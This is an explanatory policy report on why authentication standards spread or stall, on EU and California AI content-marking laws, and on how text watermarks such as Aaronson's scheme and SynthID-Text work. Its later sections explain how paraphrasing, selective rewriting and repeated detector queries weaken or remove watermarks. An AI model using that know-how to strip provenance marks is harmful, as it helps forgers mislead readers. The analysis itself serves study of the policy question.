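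More than five years after that deadline, only about half of calls arrive signed. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share at 54.8%, the highest the company has seen. The figure was 38.0% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). These numbers cover calls to carriers that use TransNexus software, so a change in its customers could explain part of the increase. According to TNS (2026), another supplier, 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller carriers.

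Many calls lose their signatures in transit because older telephone equipment can't carry them. One old network along the route is enough to remove the signature, much as a platform removes a photograph's manifest when it strips the metadata. Cloud Communications' *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains that the law has been weaker for these networks and that the FCC has proposed giving their operators two years to upgrade or adopt another method.

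Even a signed call may be a scam. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) cites an analysis of 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of the calls had a grade of A or B. In the best-known case, the carrier Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. A robocaller that uses its own number might deserve an A, because the grade covers only the caller's right to use the number.

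Some carriers also have little reason to be strict. One company told the FCC that carriers earn money from the volume of calls, not their integrity. The industry body that oversees the system could remove certificate authorities that serve dishonest carriers, but as far as the FCC knows, it has never done so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal year 2025, up from the year before, and most were about robocalls.

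The grades still carry some information. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, compared with 7.8% of calls with a C. But the mandate has not ended robocalls. In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to screen one another by investigating the companies that send them calls and refusing unsigned calls on internet-based networks.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

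Do Not Track was a browser setting that added a short signal to each request for a web page, asking the site not to track the visitor. Researchers proposed it in 2009, Firefox introduced it in 2011, and the other major browsers soon followed. Browser makers could add it easily, but the burden would have fallen on advertising companies, which used tracking data to choose which advertisements to show.

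By 2013 roughly one Firefox user in ten had turned on the Do Not Track signal, but few recipients acted on it. Twitter and Pinterest were among those that did. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body, spent years trying to agree on what counted as tracking and how a site should respond to the signal. The dispute worsened in 2012, when Microsoft decided to turn the signal on by default in Internet Explorer. Advertisers argued that a default didn't express anyone's choice and that they could ignore it. Their main US alliance left the group in 2013, and W3C closed the group in January 2019 without an agreed standard.

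California had a law about Do Not Track, but it only required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal. A site could comply by telling visitors that it ignored the signal.

Global Privacy Control, which a group of publishers, browser makers and privacy organisations launched in 2020, works in almost the same way. Its request is narrower, covering only the sale or sharing of the visitor's personal data. Californians already had a legal right to opt out of such sales, and the state's rules required businesses to treat a browser signal as a valid request. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general, including one that it had ignored the signal. Another California law requires browsers to offer such a signal from January 2027.

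Comparing Do Not Track with Global Privacy Control is the closest the four histories come to a test of what a law adds, since the technology and the industry hardly changed. The test is imperfect because the law also supplied the definition that the W3C group had failed to agree on, and a settlement doesn't show how many companies now comply. But a company that ignores Global Privacy Control in California risks a penalty, which was never true of Do Not Track.

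Browser makers could have enforced people's wishes without a law by blocking the trackers. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox eventually blocked many of them by default. Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, announced in 2020 that Chrome would phase out the cookies that many trackers rely on, but had abandoned the plan by 2025. Britain's competition regulator had raised concerns about the plan, so Google's advertising business may not fully explain the decision. Still, Google had been strict about HTTPS in Chrome, which cost it very little.

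### Comparing the cases

| Standard | Private benefit to the adopter | Gatekeeper able to refuse non-adopters | Visibility of non-compliance | Legal duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Moderate: no browser warning and a slightly better search ranking | Yes, browser makers | High, except on sites that redirect at once | None in general | 95–99% of page loads in Chrome |
| DMARC | High for brands that fraudsters imitate, low for many others | Yes, large email providers | High for the email provider, low for the reader | None in general | About half of the top million domains, often with no protection for recipients |
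| STIR/SHAKEN | Low for the carrier that signs | No carrier acted as one before the law | A missing signature is easy to see, a false grade is not | Yes, from June 2021 | About 55% of calls arrive signed, and robocalls continue |
| Do Not Track | Negative for advertising companies | Browser makers could block trackers but did not enforce the signal | Low | Only to disclose the response | Most recipients ignored it |
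| Global Privacy Control | Negative for companies that sell data | As for Do Not Track | Low for visitors, but investigators can test a site | Yes, in California and some other states | Companies that ignore it risk penalties |

The standards with an active gatekeeper spread without a general legal duty, while the two without a gatekeeper stalled until the law changed. Each form of pressure also worked best on faults that were easy to detect. Websites fixed what triggered a warning, senders published the record Gmail looked for, and carriers added signatures without always making sure the grades were right.

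### Who could be the gatekeeper for media?

A social network could refuse pictures that lack provenance marks, as Gmail refuses some unauthenticated mail. But most people's cameras can't sign photographs, a problem Gmail didn't have. Suppose a platform receives 500 AI-made pictures and 500 photographs, and nine in ten of the AI pictures but only one in ten of the photographs carry a mark. If it refused everything unmarked, it would block 50 AI pictures and 450 genuine photographs. Chrome's designers waited until nearly every site used HTTPS before planning such strict warnings, and the share of photographs that carry marks is far lower.

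The platform's strictness could also drive users to post on a rival network. Gmail's users are glad to lose spam, but a social network's users would resent losing their own holiday pictures. Many platforms, including those that The Washington Post tested, would first have to stop removing the marks themselves.

Some platforms may be creating the opposite incentive. Compare the Cloud reported that seven platforms had moved to demote AI-generated content. If a platform uses provenance marks to decide what to demote, creators gain by removing them. A gatekeeper has to penalize creators for omitting the mark rather than for including it.

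Gatekeepers further up the chain look more practical. Apple and Google could require every image generator in their app stores to mark its output, and test for this before approving an app. A company that rents out an image model could require its customers to keep the marks and cut off those that don't. In both cases the gatekeeper deals with a limited number of businesses, knows in advance that their pictures are AI-made and would not have to block genuine photographs. Neither could do anything about models that people download and run at home.

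Platforms could also refuse AI-made advertisements that lack a disclosure, since they already have a contract with each advertiser and review many advertisements before showing them. This would cost them some revenue, which may be one reason disclosure in advertisements seems so rare.

Google has the widest choice of methods because it runs a search engine, a browser, an app store, a video platform and a large advertising business, and already owns a watermark detector. It could first rank pictures with intact credentials slightly higher in image search, as it once did with encrypted pages. No major platform is known to penalise media across its service simply for lacking a provenance mark, and Google has not explained why it doesn't. The most likely reason is that a platform that did so would bear much of the burden itself, in lost posts, angry users or lost advertising, while other companies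 shared the benefit. Laws on AI labelling may change these incentives.

Four cases chosen with the question in mind can suggest this pattern but not prove it. The table has almost as many explanations as cases, and several of them occur together. HTTPS had free certificates as well as a gatekeeper, and DMARC was already spreading before Google and Yahoo acted. A gatekeeper is also not always necessary. Wi-Fi became nearly universal without one because laptops that lacked it were hard to sell. A fairer test would start from a full list of authentication standards from the same period, including obscure ones that nobody adopted, and record whether each had a gatekeeper before looking at how widely it was adopted.

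## How to judge when a law is needed, and what the first laws changed

A legislature can penalise companies that ignore a standard when no gatekeeper will. But laws are slow to pass and awkward to correct, and they bind careful companies along with careless ones, so it makes sense to rule out less burdensome remedies first.

### Four tests

The case for a law is strong when four things are true of a voluntary standard:

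1. Uptake has levelled off below what the standard's purpose needs.
2. The companies still missing would lose by joining.
3. No gatekeeper can compel them, or none that can is willing to.
4. The harm from their absence falls on outsiders, meaning people who are not their customers.

When one of these is false, a measure short of a law may work. HTTPS adoption levelled off only once nearly every page load in Chrome used it, so a law could have added little. If the companies that haven't joined would benefit once others did, they need a common start date more than a penalty. A willing gatekeeper can act faster than a parliament, as Gmail did with bulk senders. Customers who suffer the harm themselves can buy from another company.

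It is easy to apply the second test too loosely, since almost any company can name a cost. The model of adoption gives a stricter version. Once every rival has adopted, s = 1 and the company no longer loses business to rivals. Without a legal threat, it then stays out only if

c > b + n

That is, the system costs more than the company's own benefit and the full network benefit combined. The model's illustrative company, with b = 1, n = 3 and c = 2, doesn't meet this condition. It would adopt the system if enough others did, so an agreement among rivals might be enough. An image-tool company with neither benefit does meet the condition. With c = 2 and d = 4, it would adopt alone only if it expected a penalty above 6, but a penalty above 2 would be enough once all its rivals had adopted. A law that binds everyone on the same day can therefore work with a smaller penalty.

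### Media provenance in early 2026

The answers differ between the companies in the chain.

| Test | Small image generators | Social networks | Camera and phone makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake stuck below the need | Far below, trend unknown | Below, but rising | Far below, but rising |
| Would lose by joining | Often | Slightly, if at all | No |
| No gatekeeper acting | True | True | True |
| Harm falls on outsiders | True | True | Partly |

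The first test gives the weakest support for a law. The 2025 audits found low uptake among both generators and platforms, but most of the platforms had improved by March 2026. Those results don't show a plateau, and two audits five months apart couldn't establish one.

On the second test, a social network that labels AI posts probably loses little once its rivals do the same. A small generator gains nothing from marking its output, and some of its customers may have chosen it because it doesn't. App stores could have required such tools to mark their output, but none is known to have done so.

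The fourth test is the clearest. In two deepfake cases, the victims were not customers of the software that made the deepfakes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an official analysis for California's legislature, describes both. In 2024, deepfake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. In the other case, a multinational company lost $25.6 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake.

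A provenance mark would probably not have helped them. The students' classmates may well have known that the pictures were fake, and a fraudster can pick a tool that leaves no mark. Harm to outsiders is a reason for some law, but not necessarily one that requires marking. The EU has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the effective date as 2 December 2026 and the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

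By these tests, the case for a marking law was strongest for small generators, arguable for social networks and weak for cameras. California instead began with large generators. Its 2024 act covered only those with more than a million monthly users, most of which probably marked their output already. Neither California nor the EU could have applied the first test properly, because both legislated in 2024, before anyone had published the audits.

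### What the EU requires

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) lists four duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. Two concern content. The other two have little to do with provenance, since they require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it.

- Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates or manipulates images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable.
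- Under Article 50(4), a deployer, meaning someone who uses such a system professionally, must label deepfakes. The deployer must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters such as politics or health, unless a qualified person has properly reviewed it.

Most AI pictures need only the hidden mark, so the EBU's summary that the law has required a label on all AI-generated or modified content since 2 August is too broad. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that tools that only assist with editing, without substantially changing the user's input, are exempt even from the hidden mark. Ropes & Gray adds that most source code is exempt too.

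The marking duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that day. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Council of the EU adopted on 29 June, gave providers of older systems until 2 December to comply. Nobody has to mark content made before August. A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office enforces the rule when one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large platform or search engine.

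Suppose somebody in Paris uses ChatGPT to make the picture of the flood that never happened. OpenAI must mark the file. If a news site publishes the picture as a realistic scene, the site must label it. But if a private person posts it on a social network for fun, Article 50 doesn't require anyone to show a label, because the person isn't a deployer and the network only distributes the picture. So Article 50 ensures that the picture is marked when it is made, but leaves most of what happens afterwards to other laws. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) calls this approach one-sided and expresses doubt that the Digital Services Act's rules for platforms will make up for it.

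### Who signed the EU's code

The EU published its Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content on 10 June 2026. Section 1 is for providers and Section 2 is for deployers, and a company that signs a section must accept all of it. According to Verfassungsblog, providers that sign must use at least two layers of marking, generally metadata and a hidden watermark. They must also forbid users from removing the marks and offer the public a free detector.

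The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with Article 50. It may have to compare its own measures with the code's and answer more requests for information. In effect, signing reduces a company's paperwork and legal uncertainty.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, 82 of them to Section 1. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266, with 103 on Section 1. Like coalition membership, the total is a poor measure of how much content the code covers, because it counts every signatory equally. Google counts once, as do a Romanian county council and each of seven regional offices of the advertising agency McCann.

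Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed Section 1. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok and xAI were not among the signatories. None of these nine seems to have publicly refused, and some may have decided that their existing systems were enough. Apple and ElevenLabs, for example, already use SynthID.

The year before, the EU had offered a separate code for general-purpose AI models. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon among the first signatories and reports that Meta had declined. Meta later signed the transparency code, and Amazon did not. Companies seem to judge each code by what it would require of them, so a refusal to sign one is weak evidence of a company's general attitude to regulation.

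### What California requires

California added duties in stages. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the start of the 2024 act from January to 2 August 2026 and extended it to platforms, cameras and websites that offer AI models for download. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026) describes the result as a three-step plan to label AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and display both labels prominently.

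The act requires generators to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that the act doesn't cover text. As it stood in August, the act also required providers to offer a free detection tool and to let users add a visible label.

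On 30 September the state rewrote much of this with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the new law, SB 1000, removed the million-user threshold, so small generators now have the same duties as large ones. The law also dropped the optional visible label and let providers send users to another company's checking tool. If a provider knows that a customer has altered its model so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the customer's licence or send a warning. The customer then has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it. Marks tended to disappear when one company used another's model, and these rules address that only where the provider knows about the change, since SB 1000 doesn't require providers to look for it.

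| Link in the chain | EU, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the file | New systems from 2 August 2026, older ones from 2 December | Large generators from 2 August 2026, all others from 30 September |
| The camera marks the file | No duty | By default, on devices first produced for sale from 2028 |
| Editing software preserves the mark | No general duty | No general duty in the 2025 text |
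| The platform keeps the mark | No duty | From 1 January 2027 |
| The viewer sees a label | Deployers must label deepfakes | Platforms must show what the mark indicates from 1 January 2027 |

The platform rules cover social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must look for marks that follow a widely adopted specification, tell users what the marks show, and not knowingly strip them. Platforms often strip Content Credentials at upload, so these rules could change more than the duty on generators does. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, also announced a new ban on deleting digital watermarks.

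Websites that offer models for download take on a similar duty the same day, and may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the hidden disclosure. This is the only rule here that reaches models people run at home, though it doesn't stop a user from disabling the disclosure after downloading.

California's penalties are much lower than the EU's. A violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a new one. If a court counted one violation a day, a platform that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which may be less than a large social network would spend building the required system. Under Article 50, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million. California's penalty would be much larger if courts counted each unlabelled file as a separate violation, but the statute is unclear on whether they should.

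Other states are copying parts of California's act. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026) reports that Utah, Washington and Connecticut have passed provenance laws. Utah's law protects companies that adopt reasonable safeguards. There is no federal standard. Bloomberg Law wrote in June that the Trump administration might challenge California's act in court.

### China, India and South Korea

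China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, place duties on more parties than Article 50 does. They cover AI providers, platforms and the people who post content, according to Verfassungsblog. India's rules focus on platforms. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI companies to disclose that content is AI-generated.

The Chinese approach matches the chain of actors best. It also makes ordinary people responsible for what they post, which neither Article 50 nor California's act does.

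### The first four months

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked whether AI companies had released the detectors that the new laws call for. They picked 13 companies whose products passed California's million-user threshold: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, xAI (for Grok), Midjourney, Mistral, HeyGen, Synthesia, ElevenLabs, Suno and TikTok. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate realistic images or video. Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. In 243 tests, only one company's detector recognised every image from that company's own generator.

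Indicator describes the missing detectors as apparent breaches of the law. Any breaches that month would mostly have been of California's act, because providers of older systems had until December to comply with Article 50(2). A detector that misses some images is a less obvious breach, because both laws require only what is technically feasible. In the headline result, a detector that missed one image also counts the same as one that missed half.

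Six of the 13 had signed Section 1 of the EU's code and six had a detector, but not necessarily the same six. TikTok hadn't signed, but the EBU reports that it quietly launched a preview of a detector over the summer. Having a detector doesn't guarantee full compliance. When the EBU reviewed OpenAI's detector, it handled still images and audio but not video, though California's act covers video and OpenAI makes a video generator. The EBU also found that Google's detector could miss one of Google's own AI images when it was photographed on a screen.

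The law seems to have sped up the release of detectors. Google had offered one to journalists and early testers in 2025, but OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all released theirs between May and the end of summer 2026. The EBU suggests the US midterm elections in November were another motive, and Meta did describe AI transparency as one of its election priorities. But the elections don't explain why some companies committed to watermarking only once the laws applied. The best evidence of a legal effect still comes from text. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic would mark Claude's text as the new duties took effect, and OpenAI and xAI followed that autumn.

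The law had less to change in images from the big companies. In the 2025 survey of 50 image generators, eight of the ten whose owners ran their own models (80%) already marked their output. In the September 2026 upload test, 15 of 17 files (88%) carried a detectable signal, but two or three files could erase that difference. The 40 smaller tools in the 2025 survey would be much more informative about the law's effect, because most marked nothing. Retesting the same tools now that the grace period is over would be the cleanest comparison available.

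Instagram's improvement between March and September is harder to credit to the new laws, because Article 50 doesn't require platforms to label other people's uploads, and California's requirements for platforms weren't due to take effect until January. Meta may have been preparing for those requirements or responding to Indicator's criticism. The generators' marks may also have become easier for Instagram to read, which would be an indirect effect of the law.

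凤凰网科技 reports that Poland's AI office, the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, began work on 28 October. It can inspect companies, order them to correct or stop using a system, and fine them. Most large generators were on the market before August, so by 5 December 2026 their duty to mark had applied for only three days. In California, a prosecutor suing over a detector missing in August would have had to rely on wording that the state replaced 59 days after it took effect. The companies' conduct so far therefore mostly shows how they respond to the prospect of a penalty.

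### Objections to marking mandates

One objection is that the rules burden people who use AI for good reasons. Masnick argues that a mark recording only that somebody used AI groups a disabled person or a non-native speaker with a fraudster. The committee's analysis of SB 1000 gives an example from Disability Rights California. Some people with motor neurone disease or cerebral palsy speak through an AI voice, and marking that voice as synthetic misdescribes what they chose to say and may reveal a disability.

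California's first proposal made the second problem worse. The bill's author feared that fraudsters would abuse an exemption for assistive technology, and therefore proposed a hidden disclosure of whether a system was mainly assistive. The final law only postpones the problem. It exempts such systems until 2029, with a $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming the exemption, and then requires the same disclosure.

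Privacy is a more serious worry. Masnick quotes a warning from a WITNESS report that a government could, without any change to C2PA's specification, require journalists to attach a registered identity to their work. Checking a file can also create a record of who checked it. California's law partly addresses this objection. Under SB 1000, a checking tool generally can't reveal anyone's personal information without their consent, and providers may keep only what they strictly need.

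The platform rules are drafted less carefully. As passed in 2025, they forbid platforms to knowingly strip digital signatures, and the act's definition of personal data excludes information inside a signature. The filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario would want a platform to replace her signed record with one that omits her name, but the law might count that as stripping the signature. The legislature could fix this by allowing platforms to replace a signature when the new record keeps the statement about AI.

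A third objection is that each provider's detector usually recognises only that provider's marks. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, each with its own secret watermark key. A reader with a suspicious item would have to try a hundred detectors. Publishing the keys would let one program check everything, but anyone with a key can also remove or forge the watermark.

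Checking many detectors also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine pictures, independently of the others, a hundred of them would together flag 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A combined service would need much stricter settings, and would then miss more AI pictures. The EU's code offers ways to avoid checking every detector. A service could pass a query to the right provider, a readable marker in the file could identify the right detector, or providers could share one detector. Hof argues that somebody still has to set up and govern such a service, and the law doesn't name anyone to do it. Google's partners have partly done this by sharing SynthID.

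Verfassungsblog describes a "detection dilemma": the more widely available a detector is, the more easily forgers can use it to test edits until the mark disappears. It criticises the code for making public access the default for images, video and audio, where forgers have most to gain. SB 1000 lets providers set reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use. Such limits help against someone who submits a thousand versions of one picture, but a patient forger may need far fewer. The law firm Crowell & Moring also warns that people may trust the tools too much, and that sophisticated forgers could exploit this.

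Finally, a law can entrench weak technology. California's experience supports this. By June 2026, before the state's act had started to apply, SB 1000's author acknowledged that the act no longer described the leading provenance technologies accurately. TechInformed quotes the bill's finding that "AI provenance technology is still developing". The committee's analysis describes one weakness that lets people discredit a genuine photograph by feeding it into an AI system, which returns it almost unchanged but with a watermark.

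The state did correct itself quickly. SB 1000 had passed the Senate by 33 votes to 1, and the committee had no opposition on file. Even TechNet, a technology industry group, offered support if the legislature amended the bill, mainly to protect providers from liability for what their business customers do. A law that companies were fighting would have been much harder to repair. The EU avoided some of the problem because Article 50 sets a goal and leaves the methods to the code. Marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The drawback of this flexibility is delay, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the EU's common technical standards were still unfinished when the grace period ended.

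### Laws built on a voluntary standard

The best reply to the last objection is that legislators mostly required technology that others had already developed. California's platform duties apply to marks that follow "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". The statute doesn't name C2PA, but Content Credentials are the obvious candidate. When C2PA improves its specification, the duty can cover the new version without another vote. The code's two layers likewise resemble the metadata and watermarks that C2PA had already combined.

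The laws also borrowed from each other. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026; the law took effect on August 2) quotes the chairs of the group that drafted the code's marking rules, who credit California's act with an "instrumental role" in their work. A company can therefore build one system for both markets, which reduces the cost that critics worry about.

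A weakness of this reply is that companies with duties under the law help write the specification the law relies on. Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok all sit on C2PA's steering committee. They could keep the specification undemanding, and a legislature might not notice for years.

Still, the arrangement reaches companies that the coalition could not. From January 2027, X will have to check for marks that follow any widely adopted specification and show users the information in them. Apple will have to make phones first produced for sale in California from 2028 mark pictures by default, as far as is technically feasible and consistent with such specifications.

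## A worked case: watermarking AI-written text

Long before the EU's marking duty applied, OpenAI had a working watermark for AI-written text but left it unused for years, while Google began marking text in 2024. Comparing the two companies helps show what the law changed.

Text is harder to mark than a picture. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, explains that pictures contain noise people can't see, whereas readers notice almost any change to a sentence. Invisible characters hidden between words are easy to delete, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they add none. Their watermarks use the random choices a language model makes as it writes.

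### Aaronson's scheme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every candidate token a probability, and software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4.

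In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed replacing the random pick with one that only looks random. A formula takes a secret key and the few preceding words and gives each candidate a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the word with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

where p is the word's probability. If r is 0.5 for "grey" and 0.7 for "overcast", the values are

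grey: 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.315

overcast: 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.410

so the software writes "overcast", although "grey" was more likely. After a different sentence the formula would give different numbers, and over many sentences "grey" would still win 60% of the time. The exponent ensures this by pulling an unlikely word's number further towards zero.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recomputes r for each word and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)), which grows quickly as r approaches 1. In human-written text, r is unrelated to the choice of words, and the score averages 1 per word. Watermarked text scores higher because the software favoured words with a large r.

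How much higher depends on how much freedom the model had. A word it was certain of still averages 1, while a choice between two equally likely words averages 1.5. If 60% of the words in a passage were even choices of this kind and the rest were certain, the passage would average 1.3. For 200 words, the standard deviation of the average in ordinary text is 1/√200, or 0.071, so the passage lies

(1.3 − 1) / 0.071 = 4.2

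standard deviations above chance. A person's writing would score that high by luck about once in 20,000 passages.

A company could instead check how closely a text matches what its model would have written. Goedecke rejects this because people often write like a model by accident, and the company would have to run all its models on every text.

### Google's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company described in *Nature* in 2024, picks words by a knockout tournament. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities, so the same word can enter more than once, and pairs them off. In each round, it assigns every candidate a 0 or a 1 based on the key and the preceding words. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and ties are broken at random.

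A single round compares two draws from "grey" and "overcast". If only "overcast" has a 1, it wins whenever at least one draw is "overcast", which has a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If only "grey" has a 1, it wins with a probability of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If both have the same number, the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 still apply. Averaged over the four equally likely combinations, "grey" still wins 60% of the time.

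A single round only makes some words more likely to be chosen, whereas Aaronson's rule determines the choice. SynthID-Text therefore runs many rounds, 30 in the published version, with new numbers for each. By chance, about half the numbers assigned to the chosen words would be 1s, and the detector checks whether the share is higher.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (Stan, 2026) described Claude's watermark a day before Anthropic named the method, but its description is closer to a rival scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues). That scheme puts a random set of words on a "green" list and makes them more likely. This changes the model's probabilities, so complaints about worse writing apply more strongly to it than to Aaronson's scheme.

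### Text that escapes detection

The same arithmetic explains most of the failures. At an average of 1.3, a 50-word passage scores only 2.1 standard deviations above chance, which is too weak a result to accuse anyone. According to United Nations University, the EU's code excludes passages under 200 tokens.

Factual text gives the model few choices. In Anthropic's example, the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work, only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". If one word in ten were an even choice and the rest were certain, the average would be 1.05, and the detector would need about 7,200 words to reach the same 4.2 standard deviations. Computer code has the same problem, because a different term might break the program.

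Replacing a word also weakens the watermark in the words after it, because each r depends on the words before it. Suppose r depends on the four preceding words and somebody replaces a quarter of the words at random. A word keeps its correct score only if it and all four of its predecessors are unchanged, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or 24%. The average score falls from 1.3 to about 1.07, which is one standard deviation above chance for a 200-word passage.

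OpenAI's test results follow this pattern. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company set its detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. At that setting, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages of writing about psychology. Detection was "substantially lower" in mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

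Someone who wants to remove a watermark can ask a model that doesn't watermark its output to rephrase the text. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that they can't see which words carry the signal and may have to change so many that the writing suffers. But United Nations University describes an attack, presented at a 2025 conference, that estimates where the original model had many plausible word choices and rewrites only those places, which removes most of the signal and keeps the meaning. Goedecke's title is therefore about right for people who try to remove a watermark, though many others will paste the chatbot's text unchanged.

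### OpenAI's unused watermark

OpenAI built a working version of Aaronson's scheme. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that it had been ready for about a year and that, according to internal documents, it was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. The newspaper also reported that nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users surveyed in April 2023 said they would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't.

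Summaries of the survey can easily omit the second half of that condition. The survey question was about the business OpenAI might lose by watermarking first, which is d in the adoption model, so the results can't show how many users would have objected if every chatbot had a watermark. The survey also recorded only intentions, and people who threaten to leave a service often stay.

OpenAI also gave reasons that don't depend on what rivals do. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* lists two, that bad actors could easily get around the watermark and that it could disproportionately harm groups such as people who don't speak English. The worry about language is reasonable, because someone who drafts in Portuguese and has ChatGPT translate the draft gets a fully watermarked text even though the ideas are their own.

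### Why Google went first

Google put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024, the year the Journal's report appeared. The blogger mvidmar surveyed the industry shortly before the EU finished its code and found that Google was still the only company with a text watermark in production. This weakens the explanation that companies hold back because going first would put them at a disadvantage, since Google went first and Gemini kept growing.

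The most likely explanation is that Gemini's users had little to fear from a mark that hardly anyone could read. Google first offered its detector only to journalists and other early testers, so a student or an employee who used Gemini faced almost no risk of exposure. A company may lose users to rivals mainly because people can detect its mark, and only slightly because it marks its text at all. If so, it can mark its text and lose few users as long as the mark is of little use to the public.

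Google also had less to lose, because it earns most of its money from advertising, while OpenAI depends on people choosing ChatGPT. Watermarking may have had private benefits for Google too. A search company has reason to want to recognise machine-written pages. Experiments have also shown that a model trained on watermarked text can inherit a detectable trace of the watermark, which could help a developer catch a competitor training on its model's output. Google hasn't said how much any of these factors mattered.

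### Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026 and said it was complying with the AI Act. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no "durable way to scope it by region". Raschka asked why Anthropic couldn't limit it to users in the EU, since the software adds the watermark while the model is running, without retraining. A reader answered that a provider can't know where a text will end up. OpenAI later chose a regional system for its own apps, so regional watermarking is possible at least there, although unmarked text from outside the EU can still reach readers inside it.

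Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that dozens of people had posted on X about cancelling. Business Insider interviewed four who said they had cancelled, and one customer gave up a plan that starts at $100 a month. They worried less about the quality of Claude's writing than about clients, employers and institutions that restrict or scrutinise AI-generated work.

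Anthropic said within weeks of the announcement that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. It is the only source for this, and it was too early to rule out a slower loss. Still, the company would almost certainly have noticed if anything like 30% of its customers had been leaving. Unhappy customers could have switched to ChatGPT, which had no text watermark that August. However, they may have expected OpenAI to add one, because Anthropic had told them that other major developers had signed the same code.

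Some may also have left because of a change that had not yet reached them. Stan dated the start of marking to 2 August, but Anthropic said on 14 August that marking would come with future models and be added to older ones over the coming months.

### Objections to marking text

*AI text watermarking and quality loss* (Keyvan, 2026) quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who found it "unacceptable" for a writing tool to give up even "an iota" of quality to embed hidden clues. Much of this objection can be met mathematically, because a watermarked model picks only words it might have picked anyway, about as often as before. When Google DeepMind watermarked part of Gemini's traffic, it found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic reports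 the same from its internal tests.

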